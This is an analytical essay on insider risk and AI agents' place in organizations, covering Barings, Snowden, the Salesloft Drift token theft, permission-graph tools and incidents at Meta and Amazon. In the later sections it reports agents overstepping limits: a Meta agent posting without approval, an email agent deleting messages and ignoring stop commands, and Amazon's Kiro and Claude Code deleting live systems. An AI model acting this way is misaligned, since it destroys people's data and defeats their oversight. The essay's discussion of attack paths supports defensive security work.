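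A bank normally gives trading and settlement to different people. Traders in the front office make the deals, and staff in the back office record and confirm them, compare the bank's records with the other parties', and release payments. Leeson was in charge of both offices. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the inquiry, likens this to letting the person at the till also bank the day's takings, with nobody checking one against the other.

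Leeson's main trick required both of his roles. As a trader, he could arrange a deal between account 88888 and one of his official trading accounts, so that Barings was both buyer and seller. As head of the back office, he could then have the staff change the recorded price. On January 20, 1995, account 88888 bought 6,984 Nikkei contracts from an official account at 18,950 points each, but the recorded average price was 19,019. Each point was worth ¥500 per contract, so the extra 69 points gave the official account a false profit of about ¥240 million and added the same amount to the losses in 88888. He had also asked a systems consultant to remove 88888 from the daily reports to London.

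In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors recommended that Leeson give up four duties. The table lists what someone else doing each duty might have noticed. These are inferences from his methods, because nobody took over the duties.

| Leeson's duty | What another person might have noticed |
|---|---|
| Supervising back-office staff | Instructions to change the prices of completed trades |
| Signing checks | Payments that no client's order or approved trade explained |
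| Signing off reconciliations with the Singapore exchange | A large "client" account that belonged to no client |
| Reconciling the books with the bank | A payment that arrived on October 1, 1992, but appeared in the books on September 30 |

The date in the last row comes from Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a court judgment. Leeson had backdated a payment from another Barings company to hide the month-end shortfall in account 88888. Anyone with the bank statement could have seen the discrepancy. The outside auditors accepted an explanation for it without investigating, and the judge held that this was negligent.

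A regional manager told the internal auditors that Leeson would immediately give up all four duties. Leeson never gave up any of them, and the losses kept growing.

| Period | Reported result | Actual result | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million profit | £21 million loss | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million profit | £185 million loss | £208 million |
| January–February 1995 | £18.6 million profit | £619 million loss | £827 million |

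Closing the remaining trades brought Barings's total loss to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The bank had about £350 million of capital at the end of 1994.

The Independent reported that Leeson lost £93 million in the first half of 1994 and £92 million in the second, which brought his cumulative loss to about £116 million by the middle of the year and £208 million by the end. If Barings had followed the auditors' recommendation that fall, and whoever took over Leeson's back-office duties had discovered account 88888, the bank would probably have lost an amount between those two totals and might well have survived.

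Leeson showed little skill as a trader. He lost money in every period and did nothing to limit his losses if the market turned against him. The Reserve Bank of Australia's summary of the inquiry describes neither the products nor the business as particularly complex. Concealing the losses was harder. For more than two years, he had to invent entries at the end of most months, reverse them the next day, and keep several groups of colleagues from sharing what they knew. His years in settlements presumably helped. But once he disappeared, managers found the account within hours, according to a Singapore report described in The Independent.

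His skill also can't explain why the loss grew 36-fold between the end of 1993 and the collapse. After the Kobe earthquake in January 1995, the Japanese market fell and Leeson made larger bets. Barings' offices in London and Tokyo paid for them, sending Singapore $835 million in January and February. Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that London had advanced money without independently checking whether the requests were valid (Hansard, 1995). Leeson's access to this money came from his position, as did his control of the back office.

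The 2003 judgment partly counters this account. The judge found that small brokers in Singapore usually had one person running both offices, and that this only minimally increased the risk of unauthorized trading. Other managers evidently held similar positions without ruining their employers, so the position alone did not produce the fraud. But the judge was considering what auditors should have suspected in 1992 and 1993, which concerns how likely fraud was rather than how much it could cost, and few small brokers can have had a parent company that would send them hundreds of millions of dollars on request. The judge also found that Leeson's managers would have prevented or detected the fraud if they had done their jobs.

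### An administrator at the National Security Agency

Edward Snowden was a contractor who worked as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of classified documents about the agency's surveillance. People still disagree about whether the disclosures did more good than harm, but the agency had not authorized them.

Leeson's power came from holding two jobs that should have checked each other. An administrator can have comparable power in a single job, because maintaining a system often requires the ability to read and copy its contents. A 2016 review by the House intelligence committee estimated that Snowden took about 1.5 million documents and said he used common bulk-download tools. Snowden has disputed the committee's account. By either account, he needed more technical skill than the credit union employees did, but he was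 hired for that skill.

The agency responded mainly by limiting how many people held administrator positions and what they could do alone. Its director, Keith Alexander, told Congress in June 2013 that the agency was working on a rule requiring two people for certain administrator actions. That August he announced a plan to cut the number of system administrators by about 90%. A 2016 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of users with privileged access and had not fully put in place the technology to monitor them.

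### Cases that nobody counted

All of these insiders were caught or, in Snowden's case, identified themselves, which could seriously distort the evidence about skill. Suppose that half of all bank frauds use ordinary commands and half use sophisticated methods, and that investigators discover 60% of the ordinary frauds but only 9% of the sophisticated ones. Then 60 of every 69 known cases, or 87%, would be ordinary. This matches the figure in the 2004 report, even though the true share in this example is 50%.

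Nobody knows what share of insider cases is detected. Randazzo and colleagues say that they can draw no conclusions about unreported cases, and that companies may keep quiet to avoid bad publicity. Some of the known insiders tried to stay hidden. One knew that audits were most likely at the end of a month, quarter or year, and timed his fraud to avoid them. Such timing takes no technical training, so even the ordinary frauds in the sample may be clumsier than those that went undetected.

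The bias is probably weaker for sabotage, because people notice when a server stops working, however clever the saboteur is. Keeney and colleagues found that 76% of the saboteurs had tried to conceal their identities or actions, and investigators identified them anyway. But a saboteur who hid well enough could pass for an outside hacker and be missing from a study of insiders.

The CERT Insider Threat Center's later, larger study of insider fraud built on the 2004 report and has the same problem, because it also used Secret Service case files and followed incidents from their beginning to prosecution. The incidents in the two earlier reports are also more than twenty years old, so the reports' percentages may no longer describe banks where most work happens online. Those percentages also don't measure how common insider attacks are.

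A case can also go unrecorded because the insider was lucky. By early February 1995, Leeson had won back everything he had lost since the start of the year. A trader who recovered all his losses could close the hidden account and collect a bonus, and his employer would never learn how much it had risked.

### Employees and agents

The comparison between insiders and AI agents works best for ordinary access. If a payments agent uses its own login to pay a false supplier, its actions will look much like the rest of its work. Randazzo and colleagues describe the same problem with people, noting that most intrusion detection tools are not designed to catch legitimate commands from an employee's own account. A firm that replaces an agent but doesn't deactivate its access tokens (the digital keys that let it act in other systems) makes the same mistake as employers who forgot to revoke departing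 administrators' access.

Human insiders and AI agents are much less comparable in skill. Bank clerks in the 1990s seldom knew how to write a program that would delete files on a thousand servers, and people who did know usually had technical jobs. An AI agent can have a clerk's job and a programmer's abilities, because a firm may use the same model for both jobs. Clerks with ordinary access did little technical damage in the 2004 sample, but that is poor evidence of what such an agent could do.

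The nearest human equivalent in the 2004 report is a currency trader who had studied some computer science. He wrote much of the software his employer used to record, confirm and audit trades, and designed it to conceal his illegal trades. As at Barings, the reporting lines helped him. His supervisor also managed the auditors, who were told to stop raising concerns in case the trader became frustrated and quit. He had programming skill as well as a trader's position, and the auditors found it nearly impossible to detect what he was doing.

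Agents also lack most of the motives in these cases. Financial gain motivated 81% of the bank insiders, and revenge played a part in 84% of the sabotage. An agent has no debts and hasn't been passed over for promotion, so it has fewer reasons to cause harm, but managers also lose the warning signs that people often give. Four-fifths of the saboteurs had already worried someone with their behaviour, often by arguing with coworkers or skipping work. In 85% of the banking incidents, another person knew at least part of what the insider was planning or doing.

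An agent also has no career to lose, so a firm using one would lose whatever protection it gets from employees' fear of punishment. The two reports leave unclear how well deterrence works on people. About 65% of the bank insiders had not considered the possible consequences for themselves, and 85% of the saboteurs had not considered how severe those consequences could be. But employees deterred by the prospect of prison would not appear in either report, and there could be many of them.

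AI agents also differ from human insiders in speed and in how many copies can run at once. Customers detected 35% of the banking incidents, but their complaints limit the harm only if the fraud is slow enough for someone to open a statement and notice it. An agent could send thousands of payments before the first complaint, unless the bank capped what it could send in a day. Each human insider had at most a few accomplices, but a firm may run hundreds of copies of one model. If they all misread the same kind of invoice, the same error would occur in every office at once. Having one copy approve another's payments may not help much, since the approver could make the same mistake.

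Agents are also easier to study than employees because they can be copied. Barings could not have tested a copy of Leeson to see how he would behave without control of the back office. However, an agent that recognizes a simulation may behave better in it than it would with real money.

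## The Drift chat agent and the data of hundreds of companies

Nick Leeson and the two credit union employees misused access that their employers had given them. An outsider can do similar damage by stealing the access of a trusted employee or program. In August 2025, thieves used access that belonged to Drift, a chat agent for sales teams, to copy customer records from many companies. They did not have to trick the agent or even exchange a message with it.

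### From a chat window to the customer database

Companies put the Drift chatbot on their websites so that visitors could contact them. Salesloft, which makes software for sales departments, bought Drift in 2024. According to The Record, customers typically connected the chatbot to other systems, including Salesforce, to keep track of their contacts with buyers. Many companies store their customer records in Salesforce. A reply to *How can Drift be integrated into Salesforce?* on the software review site G2 lists what the two exchanged: potential customers, contacts, conversations and meetings, plus a read-only view of accounts and sales opportunities.

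To connect Drift to Salesforce, a customer's administrator logged in to Salesforce once and approved the link. Salesforce then issued an access token, which Drift could use from then on instead of a password. Most such tokens work for whoever holds them, like a hotel key card. Drift needed a token for every customer, so anyone who broke into where it stored them could get into many companies at once.

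Salesloft described the break-in on what is now Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, an intruder used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing software code, to download code, add a guest user and set up automated jobs. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. When CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* appeared that September, Salesloft had still not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or the cloud environment.

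The thefts from customers ran from August 8 to at least August 18. Google's security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. The thieves exported large amounts of data from Salesforce, then searched it for passwords and keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud.

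Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, reported that the thieves first logged in to its Salesforce records on August 12. Over the next few days they worked out what kinds of records there were and how many. On August 17 they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Customers sometimes paste keys into a support request when something isn't working, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the copied text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

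Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20, which ended the thefts. Cloudflare didn't hear about the problem until August 23, six days after the thieves had finished copying its support cases. On August 28 Larsen and colleagues added that the thieves had used tokens for Drift's email feature to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft took the agent offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16.

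Nobody has published a firm count of the companies that lost data. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reported that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organizations, according to Austin Larsen, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers." Google's figure includes companies from which the thieves tried and failed to steal data. When CyberScoop published its September article, nearly 40 companies had publicly said that the attacks affected them, and more than 20 of those companies sell security products.

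### The token worked without the agent

The thieves stole Drift's tokens and used a custom program to send their own requests to Salesforce, so Drift's ability as a chat agent played no part in the theft. The tokens would have given access to the same records even if the model behind Drift had been much better or much worse.

Zscaler, a security company, is close to a test of this. It had stopped using Drift in July 2025 for reasons unrelated to security, but had left the token active while it checked that nothing still depended on it. It planned to retire the token at the end of August. Before then, the thieves took customers' names, contact details and licensing information, along with the text of some support cases. Zscaler had no working chat agent at the time, so the agent's capability can't have contributed to the theft. The place it still had in the company's permission graph was enough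 to give the thieves access.

Okta, which sells login software, was in the opposite situation. It was using Drift, and the thieves tried its token too.

| Company | Using Drift in August 2025? | Token for Salesforce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Yes | Active | Thieves copied support cases |
| Zscaler | No | Active | Thieves copied customer details and some support cases |
| Okta | Yes | Active, but only from approved network addresses | Attempts failed |

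The attempts failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept requests only from approved network addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). The thieves had a valid token but were connecting from an address that wasn't approved. Okta also recommends tying each token to a cryptographic key held by the program that first requested it. The program must use the key to prove its identity, so a copied token is useless without the key.

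The customers in this comparison used the same vendor and were targeted by the same thieves, but they had set up their connections differently. The comparison is imperfect because the thieves may not have tried equally hard everywhere. Okta's chief security officer told CyberScoop that they made only a short burst of attempts there and probably ran one script against all their targets. At Cloudflare, they came back repeatedly over several days. The thieves had also been inside Drift's cloud environment, and if they had managed to send their requests from Drift's own servers, Okta's address list would presumably have let them through. Their skill might therefore have mattered a good deal at Okta, where they had a control to get past, although the chatbot's skill made no difference at any of the companies.

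In a similar theft that began in late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, whose software helps businesses look after existing customers, and used them to enter Salesforce accounts. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that tokens from more than 200 organizations were exposed. Okta describes Drift as an AI chatbot and Gainsight simply as customer management software. The attackers used the same method for both, as one would expect if the AI model was irrelevant.

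Capability may still have had an indirect effect. Companies buy a chatbot because it is good at talking to customers, and each new buyer adds a token to the vendor's collection, so a better Drift might have had 1,000 connected customers and a worse one 50. The chance that a token theft succeeds depends on the security of the vendor and the customer, whereas the chance of success in the first section's table of expected losses depended on the model. In a token theft, the model affects the loss only through the number of companies that connect it.

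### Counting what a thief can reach

Probably few of Drift's customers thought of their chatbot as a route into hundreds of other companies. The number of things a thief can reach, counted by following permissions as in the earlier payroll example, depends heavily on where the thief starts. Suppose a vendor stores one token for each of three customers, each token opens one database, and each database contains passwords to two more systems. A thief who starts with one customer's token can reach three things, the database and the two systems. A thief who starts in the vendor's token store can reach twelve, made up of three tokens, three databases and six systems. With 700 customers, the total would be 2,800.

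A customer that mapped its own permissions would not see the 2,800, because its map would contain only its own token. Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that one token stolen from Salesloft had given the thieves access to the tokens of any organization linked to Drift. Only Salesloft's map would have included that stolen token.

Within a single organization, a complete map of permissions is possible but too large for anyone to read. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes software built at Microsoft Research to find the few permissions on such a map that matter most in "identity snowball attacks". When an employee logs in to a computer, the computer receives a ticket that lets it act on her behalf, much as a token lets Drift act for a customer. An attacker who takes over the computer can use the ticket to take over any other machine she administers, look there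 for other people's tickets, and use those in the same way.

They drew the organization as a graph whose arrows show what controls what. A computer controls the accounts of people who log in to it. An account controls the machines it administers and has the powers of every group it belongs to. A group controls the machines its members may administer. The graph included 197,631 computers, 91,563 accounts and about 4.5 million arrows, based on records from eight and a half days in March 2007.

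They then picked 1,000 computers at random from those that someone had logged in to. From 981 of them, an attacker could reach more than 1,000 other machines if people kept logging in to the same computers. When the researchers instead assumed that every ticket vanished immediately after use and no login recurred, an attacker who began at a typical machine could still take over more than 700 others within a day.

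### Which permissions to remove

An organization can't remove all of its permissions, because people need them to work. Suppose an account can administer 200 servers, and its owner also logs in to five office computers with it. An attacker who takes over any of the five can reach all 200 servers, so there are 1,000 routes from an office computer to a server. Each server permission is on five of these routes, and each login is on 200. Removing five server permissions would close 25 routes, while stopping the five logins would close all 1,000, and the administrator could still manage every server from a secure machine.

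Heat-ray applies the same reasoning to a graph with millions of arrows. It looks for a small set of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large pieces that can't reach each other, which is called the sparsest cut problem. Computing an exact answer would take far too long, so the program samples up to 1,000 points and counts how many of the shortest paths to and from them cross each arrow. This count is close to Freeman's betweenness, but is for arrows rather than points.

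People need some of the arrows that would be best to cut, so the program proposes 900 cuts at a time for an administrator to accept or reject. It uses these decisions to estimate how disruptive cutting each remaining arrow would be, based on features such as the number of accounts and machines at either end. It then proposes another 900 cuts.

Dunagan and colleagues ran ten rounds. They also tried simpler rules, which looked at the permissions and logins of only one group or account at a time, and gave each rule the same number of proposals. The number of starting computers from which an attacker could reach more than 1,000 others fell as follows.

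| Changes made | Starting computers (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Heat-ray, first round | 453 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |
| Remove administrator rights from groups with many members and many machines | 503 |
| Let powerful accounts log in to only one machine | 776 |
| Both simple rules | 240 |

The fall from 981 to 41 is a reduction of 96%. Most of the early progress came from very few changes. In the first round, the researchers removed administrator rights from nine groups, some with thousands of members, and changed 69 automated scripts that had been logging in everywhere with powerful accounts. Over all ten rounds, they accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals in less than three hours, following guidelines they had developed with the organization's IT staff.

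Only 2.4% of the 3,000 largest groups had administrator rights on any machine, so there was little for a rule based on size alone to remove. A security team that wants to reduce the reach of its AI agents could make the same mistake of judging by size if it starts with the agent that has the most permissions. The agent in the payroll example had only one permission, which led to the firm's payment files.

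These figures come from a single organization almost twenty years ago, and the researchers measured the improvement on the graph, not against real attackers. They also assumed that an attacker could follow every arrow, so the 96% describes only the effect of position, with the attacker's capability fixed at its maximum.

An attacker's ability matters more on longer routes. Suppose that a weak attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each step and a strong one 90%, that the steps are independent, and that a failure ends the attempt. On a route with one step, the strong attacker succeeds 1.8 times as often. On a route with four steps, the weak one gets through about 6% of the time and the strong one about 66%, which is more than ten times as often. If a company removes the shortcuts in its permission graph but leaves some long routes open, it becomes safer against both attackers, but the gap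 between them grows. The thieves who robbed Drift's customers could go straight from the token to the data in one step, so skill could make little difference.

### Agents that influence other agents

Heat-ray's arrows represent outright control. An AI agent can also affect what happens by writing something that another agent reads, which wouldn't appear on a map of control. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, July 2026) proposed a way to include this influence. A review based on least privilege covers what an agent can access, while Parisel's "least autonomy" also covers what the agent could bring about through other agents.

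The method first arranges everything the company owns in a tree, with the company at the top, departments or divisions below it, and individual files and systems at the bottom. The distance between two resources depends on the lowest point in the tree that contains both. If that point is *D* levels below the top, the distance is 2<sup>−(2*D* + 1)</sup>. Two resources that meet only at the top have *D* = 0 and a distance of 2<sup>−1</sup>, or 0.5. If departments are one level below the top, two resources that share a department but nothing below it have *D* = 1 and a distance of 2<sup>−3</sup>, or 0.125. Each further level divides the distance by four.

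Parisel then multiplies the distance by a number between 1 and 2 that reflects sensitivity. The number is higher for resources that involve secrets, could cause harm if altered, or give access to other things. For a pair of resources, Parisel uses the higher of their two numbers.

| Where the resources meet | Distance | With a multiplier of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the company | 0.5 | 1 |
| Same department | 0.125 | 0.25 |
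| Same team within a department | 0.03125 | 0.0625 |

The multiplier can at most double a distance, while moving up a level quadruples it. Two highly sensitive resources in one department (0.25) therefore score lower than two ordinary ones in different departments (0.5). The idea is that a company separates things for a reason, so an agent that spans the separation deserves more attention.

Next comes the influence graph, which joins agents instead of resources. An arrow from one agent to another requires two things. The first agent must be able to write to something the second can read, or the two must be able to send each other messages. In addition, the greatest distance between what the first can write and what the second can read must reach a threshold that the company chooses. (For agents that exchange messages, the calculation uses everything either of them can do, and the influence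 counts in both directions.)

Suppose a chat agent writes notes on visitors in the sales department's customer database. A refund agent reads those notes, reads customers' bank details in the finance department, and sends refunds. The two agents share the database, so the first condition holds. In the company's hierarchy, the database and the bank details meet only at the top. If the bank details have a multiplier of 2, the distance between the two is 0.5 × 2 = 1. With a threshold of 0.25, the graph gets an arrow from the chat agent to the refund agent. There is no arrow back, because the refund agent writes nothing that the chat agent reads.

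Parisel then adds the refund agent's permissions to the chat agent's "effective autonomy." If a visitor got the chat agent to note that the firm had promised him $5,000, the refund agent might pay him. An ordinary review could miss this, because it would find that the chat agent can write in one database and has no access to money. The influence graph shows the possibility before anyone has tried it. The method can also flag two agents that each look harmless alone, such as when one can approve access that the other will use.

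The score depends only on the system's design, so it is the same for any model. A refund agent that checks every promise with a manager gets the same arrow as one that accepts every note. Parisel acknowledges this and treats an arrow as a reason for review, not as evidence that influence will occur. The graph is also a snapshot, so it would miss an agent that gained new permissions while it worked.

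The method has no empirical support yet, because Parisel has demonstrated it only on an invented company with ten agents and has not applied it to a real company or to past incidents. The results also depend heavily on choices the company makes, such as how to draw the tree and where to set the threshold. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering are two levels down, within an operations division, so two ordinary resources in finance are only 1/32 apart. They would be 1/8 apart if departments came directly below the top. A useful test would be to score agents in many companies and check whether pairs with arrows had more incidents over the following year than pairs without.

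Drift would probably have been a hard case for Parisel's measure. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero, so looking up one visitor's record scores the same as copying the whole database. If a company treated contacts and support cases as separate resources in its sales department, access to both would score no more than 0.25, well below the limit of 0.5 for a single agent in Parisel's example. The token store that linked the companies was in Salesloft's cloud, outside every customer's tree.

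### What least privilege would have changed

Least privilege could have reduced what the thieves took from each company. Neither Google's report nor Salesloft's statements list the permissions that came with each token, but the loss of support cases at Cloudflare suggests that some tokens allowed more than a sales chatbot needed. The description of Drift's Salesforce connection on G2, a weak source, doesn't mention support cases. A company that wanted Drift to open a case when a visitor asked for help could in principle have let the agent create new cases without reading old ones. The thieves would then have missed the 104 tokens in Cloudflare's support cases, which could have given them a way into its customers' systems.

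Granting broad permissions is convenient because nobody has to work out which ones a program needs. Adobe tells customers of Marketo Measure, another marketing tool, that they can connect it to Salesforce through an administrator's account because such accounts often already have the necessary privileges. Chili Piper, which makes a sales tool, advises customers to grant access to particular types of record instead of permission to modify everything. After the theft, Cloudflare advised giving vendors only the minimum access they need and never an administrator account.

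However, a sales agent has to know who the customers are, so even a carefully limited token for Drift would probably have given access to names, email addresses and phone numbers. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes that company's losses as mostly business contact details, along with sales account information and basic case data.

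The rule also usually limits which records an account may open, not how many or how fast. A chatbot might reasonably look up one customer at a time as visitors arrive, but it has no obvious need to export every support case in three minutes. A limit on bulk exports would have let Drift do its job and made the theft slower and easier to notice, although the thieves could still have copied records a few at a time.

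Permissions should also end when the need for them does. Zscaler's token no longer served any purpose in August. Secureworks, another security company, had removed Drift and all its connections in April, according to Sophos' *Advisory* (2025). Sophos itself still used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce. It said this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data, though it reported that some low-risk data had been exposed. Both companies gave up some convenience, but neither had a token connecting Drift directly to Salesforce that a thief could steal.

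None of these measures would have kept the thieves out of Drift's token store. Okta's address list stopped them without limiting what the token could open, but it took a lot of work to set up, and many software vendors don't offer the option. Before the attack, Drift had published the addresses it used, so other customers could have made a similar list for Salesforce.

Least privilege would have helped most inside Salesloft. If the intruder had been unable to reach Drift's cloud environment from the GitHub account, every customer would have been safe, whatever permissions they had granted Drift. After the theft, Clari/Salesloft reported that it had cut privileges to the lowest level each function needed, replaced credentials and shortened login sessions on internal systems. Customers could not have made those changes themselves, and would have had difficulty knowing that the changes were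 needed. Zscaler's security chief told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed his company's security questionnaire, and probably hundreds of others.

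## An agent's advice at Meta and an agent's access at Amazon

The thieves who robbed Drift's customers needed only the agent's tokens. At Meta and Amazon, the agents themselves made mistakes, with no attacker involved. Meta's agent gave bad advice, which an employee followed, and Amazon's agent reportedly deleted part of a live system. Both companies replied that a person could have done the same, which puts the blame on the agent's place in the organization rather than on the agent.

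### A reply on Meta's internal forum

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyze it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to internal messages and an incident report seen by The Information. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that only the engineer was supposed to see the answer.

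An employee acted on the agent's advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff could see company and user data they weren't authorized to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that no user data was mishandled, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta had no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

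The agent changed no access settings. It posted a message, and an employee who believed the message had the permissions to change them. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach." A map of the agent's own permissions would have made it look nearly harmless. Parisel's influence graph would not have shown the danger either, unless it included the people who read the forum as well as the agents.

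The engineer's approval might not have helped. The Verge notes that it's unclear whether the engineer meant to post the answer anyway. The employee who acted on it also knew that it came from a bot, according to Clayton, who cited a footer disclosing this and the employee's own reply.

A month earlier, another agent at Meta had caused trouble without having to convince anyone. Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, had asked an agent built on the open-source platform OpenClaw to sort her email. It deleted messages despite her instructions and ignored her commands to stop. The agent had direct access to her inbox, just as Amazon's coding agent had direct access to the system it was working on.

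### Thirteen hours at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, could not use Cost Explorer for about 13 hours. Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending on AWS. Two months later, the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment."

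Employees told Rosner-Uddin that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval before making such changes, but those involved did not ask for it. One senior employee described this outage and an earlier one involving the AI tool Amazon Q Developer as "small but entirely foreseeable."

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI, and specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that an account can use). It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had inquired about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that by default Kiro asks for authorization before acting, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false."

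Amazon and its critics disagree less about the December interruption than their tone suggests. Amazon blames the role and its critics blame the agent, but both accounts involve permissions that were too broad, and Amazon's statement doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. If both accounts are right, the outage required a bad decision and a role that let the decision take effect, so removing either would have prevented the outage.

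Kiro's position also helps explain why so few people noticed the 13-hour outage. A different AWS outage in October 2025 lasted only slightly longer, 15 hours, but took ChatGPT and many other services offline. Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. That software was presumably much less capable than Kiro generally, but far more depended on the systems it could disrupt.

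### Swapping the actor

Amazon said that the December problem could have occurred with any developer tool, AI-powered or not, or with a manual action. Clayton said much the same about the bad advice at Meta. We can turn their defence into a test by asking whether the harm could still have happened with a different actor in the same place and the permissions, readers and approvals unchanged.

Neither harm required an AI. An engineer with Kiro's role could have deleted the environment, and a colleague could have posted the same wrong answer on the forum. Once an agent had made the mistake, the damage depended on its place in the organization. A firm can therefore limit the damage by narrowing a role, even if it knows nothing about the model that will use it. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which protects against mistakes by engineers as well as agents.

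However, showing that a person *could* have made the same mistake doesn't show that a person would have made it as often. Suppose deleting a live environment costs $100,000. An engineer makes four changes a day and wrongly deletes an environment once in 10,000 changes. An agent in the same role makes 20 changes a day and makes that mistake once in 2,000.

| | Expected loss per day with a broad role ($100,000 per mistake) | With a narrow role ($1,000 per mistake) |
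|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $40 | $0.40 |
| Agent | $1,000 | $10 |

Anyone in the broad role could cause the $100,000 loss, so the companies' defence is true in this example. But replacing the engineer with the agent still makes the expected loss 25 times as large. The agent's higher error rate and its speed each contribute a factor of five.

A "user access control issue" can also be a mistake in deploying AI, because somebody decided to deploy the agent with its operator's permissions.

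### Would a person have made the same mistake?

Amazon told Rosner-Uddin that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. However, Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites a CodeRabbit report on 470 proposed changes to open-source software, which found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. CodeRabbit sells code review, so it benefits from this finding. Most such issues are also much less serious than deleting a live system, and the report dates from December 2025, before the current models. The report is a reason to doubt that AI tools and people make mistakes at the same rate, but it doesn't show how much Kiro's error rate differed from an Amazon engineer's.

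Speed can change the approval chain as well as the number of mistakes. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether." If colleagues read a person's changes closely but approve an agent's with little scrutiny, then an agent that replaces that person doesn't have the same place in the organization, because fewer of its assigned reviewers actually check its work.

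Agents may also make mistakes that nobody thought to guard against. Alexey Grigorev, a software engineer, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on his new laptop, the agent treated the live site as something it could safely delete and erased a database containing years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He blamed himself for letting the agent handle the changes from start to finish, which had removed the safety checks. Someone who had run the site for years would probably have hesitated before deleting its database, even with the same faulty setup. Similarly, The Verge points out that a person at Meta might have tested the advice before sharing it.

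A better model might have avoided any of these errors. If so, capability mattered too, even though the agent's place in the organization determined how much damage each error did. But skill can't fully make up for missing information. A better model might have noticed that something was wrong with Grigorev's setup and asked him about it, or it might have deleted the database anyway. Amazon could test the effect of capability by giving several models Kiro's task and permissions in a copy of the system and counting how often each one deleted the environment.

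### How often people follow wrong advice

Letting agents recommend changes but not make them, one possible response to the Kiro incident, would put Kiro in much the same position as Meta's forum agent. Amazon has had trouble with that arrangement too. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out. Amazon said only one of the recent outages involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

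As with Kiro, there is a dispute about how much AI contributed. A briefing note for an Amazon meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents," according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Roytburg reports that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have.

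A firm gains more by restricting an agent to advice if its staff reject bad advice more often. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and let most of them consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions randomly made the assistant right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, of 359 participants, those who opened the chat followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

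This experiment separates position from capability unusually well because only the quality of the assistant's advice varied. The assistant was always an optional adviser with no power to enter an answer. People followed it nearly as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so most of its influence did not depend on accuracy. The quality of the advice determined whether that influence helped or hurt. PsyPost reported that people without the assistant answered about 46% of the problems correctly, while those with it answered 71% correctly when it was right and 31% when it was wrong.

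Other experiments used different people and tasks. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice from a model that was right 75% of the time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from more than one AI.

| Study | Who received wrong advice | What they did |
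|---|---|---|
| *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* | People who chose to open the chat | Followed it 79.8% of the time |
| *AI Knows Best?* | Members of the public | Answered wrongly 75.5% of the time |
| *AI Knows Best?* | Tutors | Answered wrongly 66.0% of the time |
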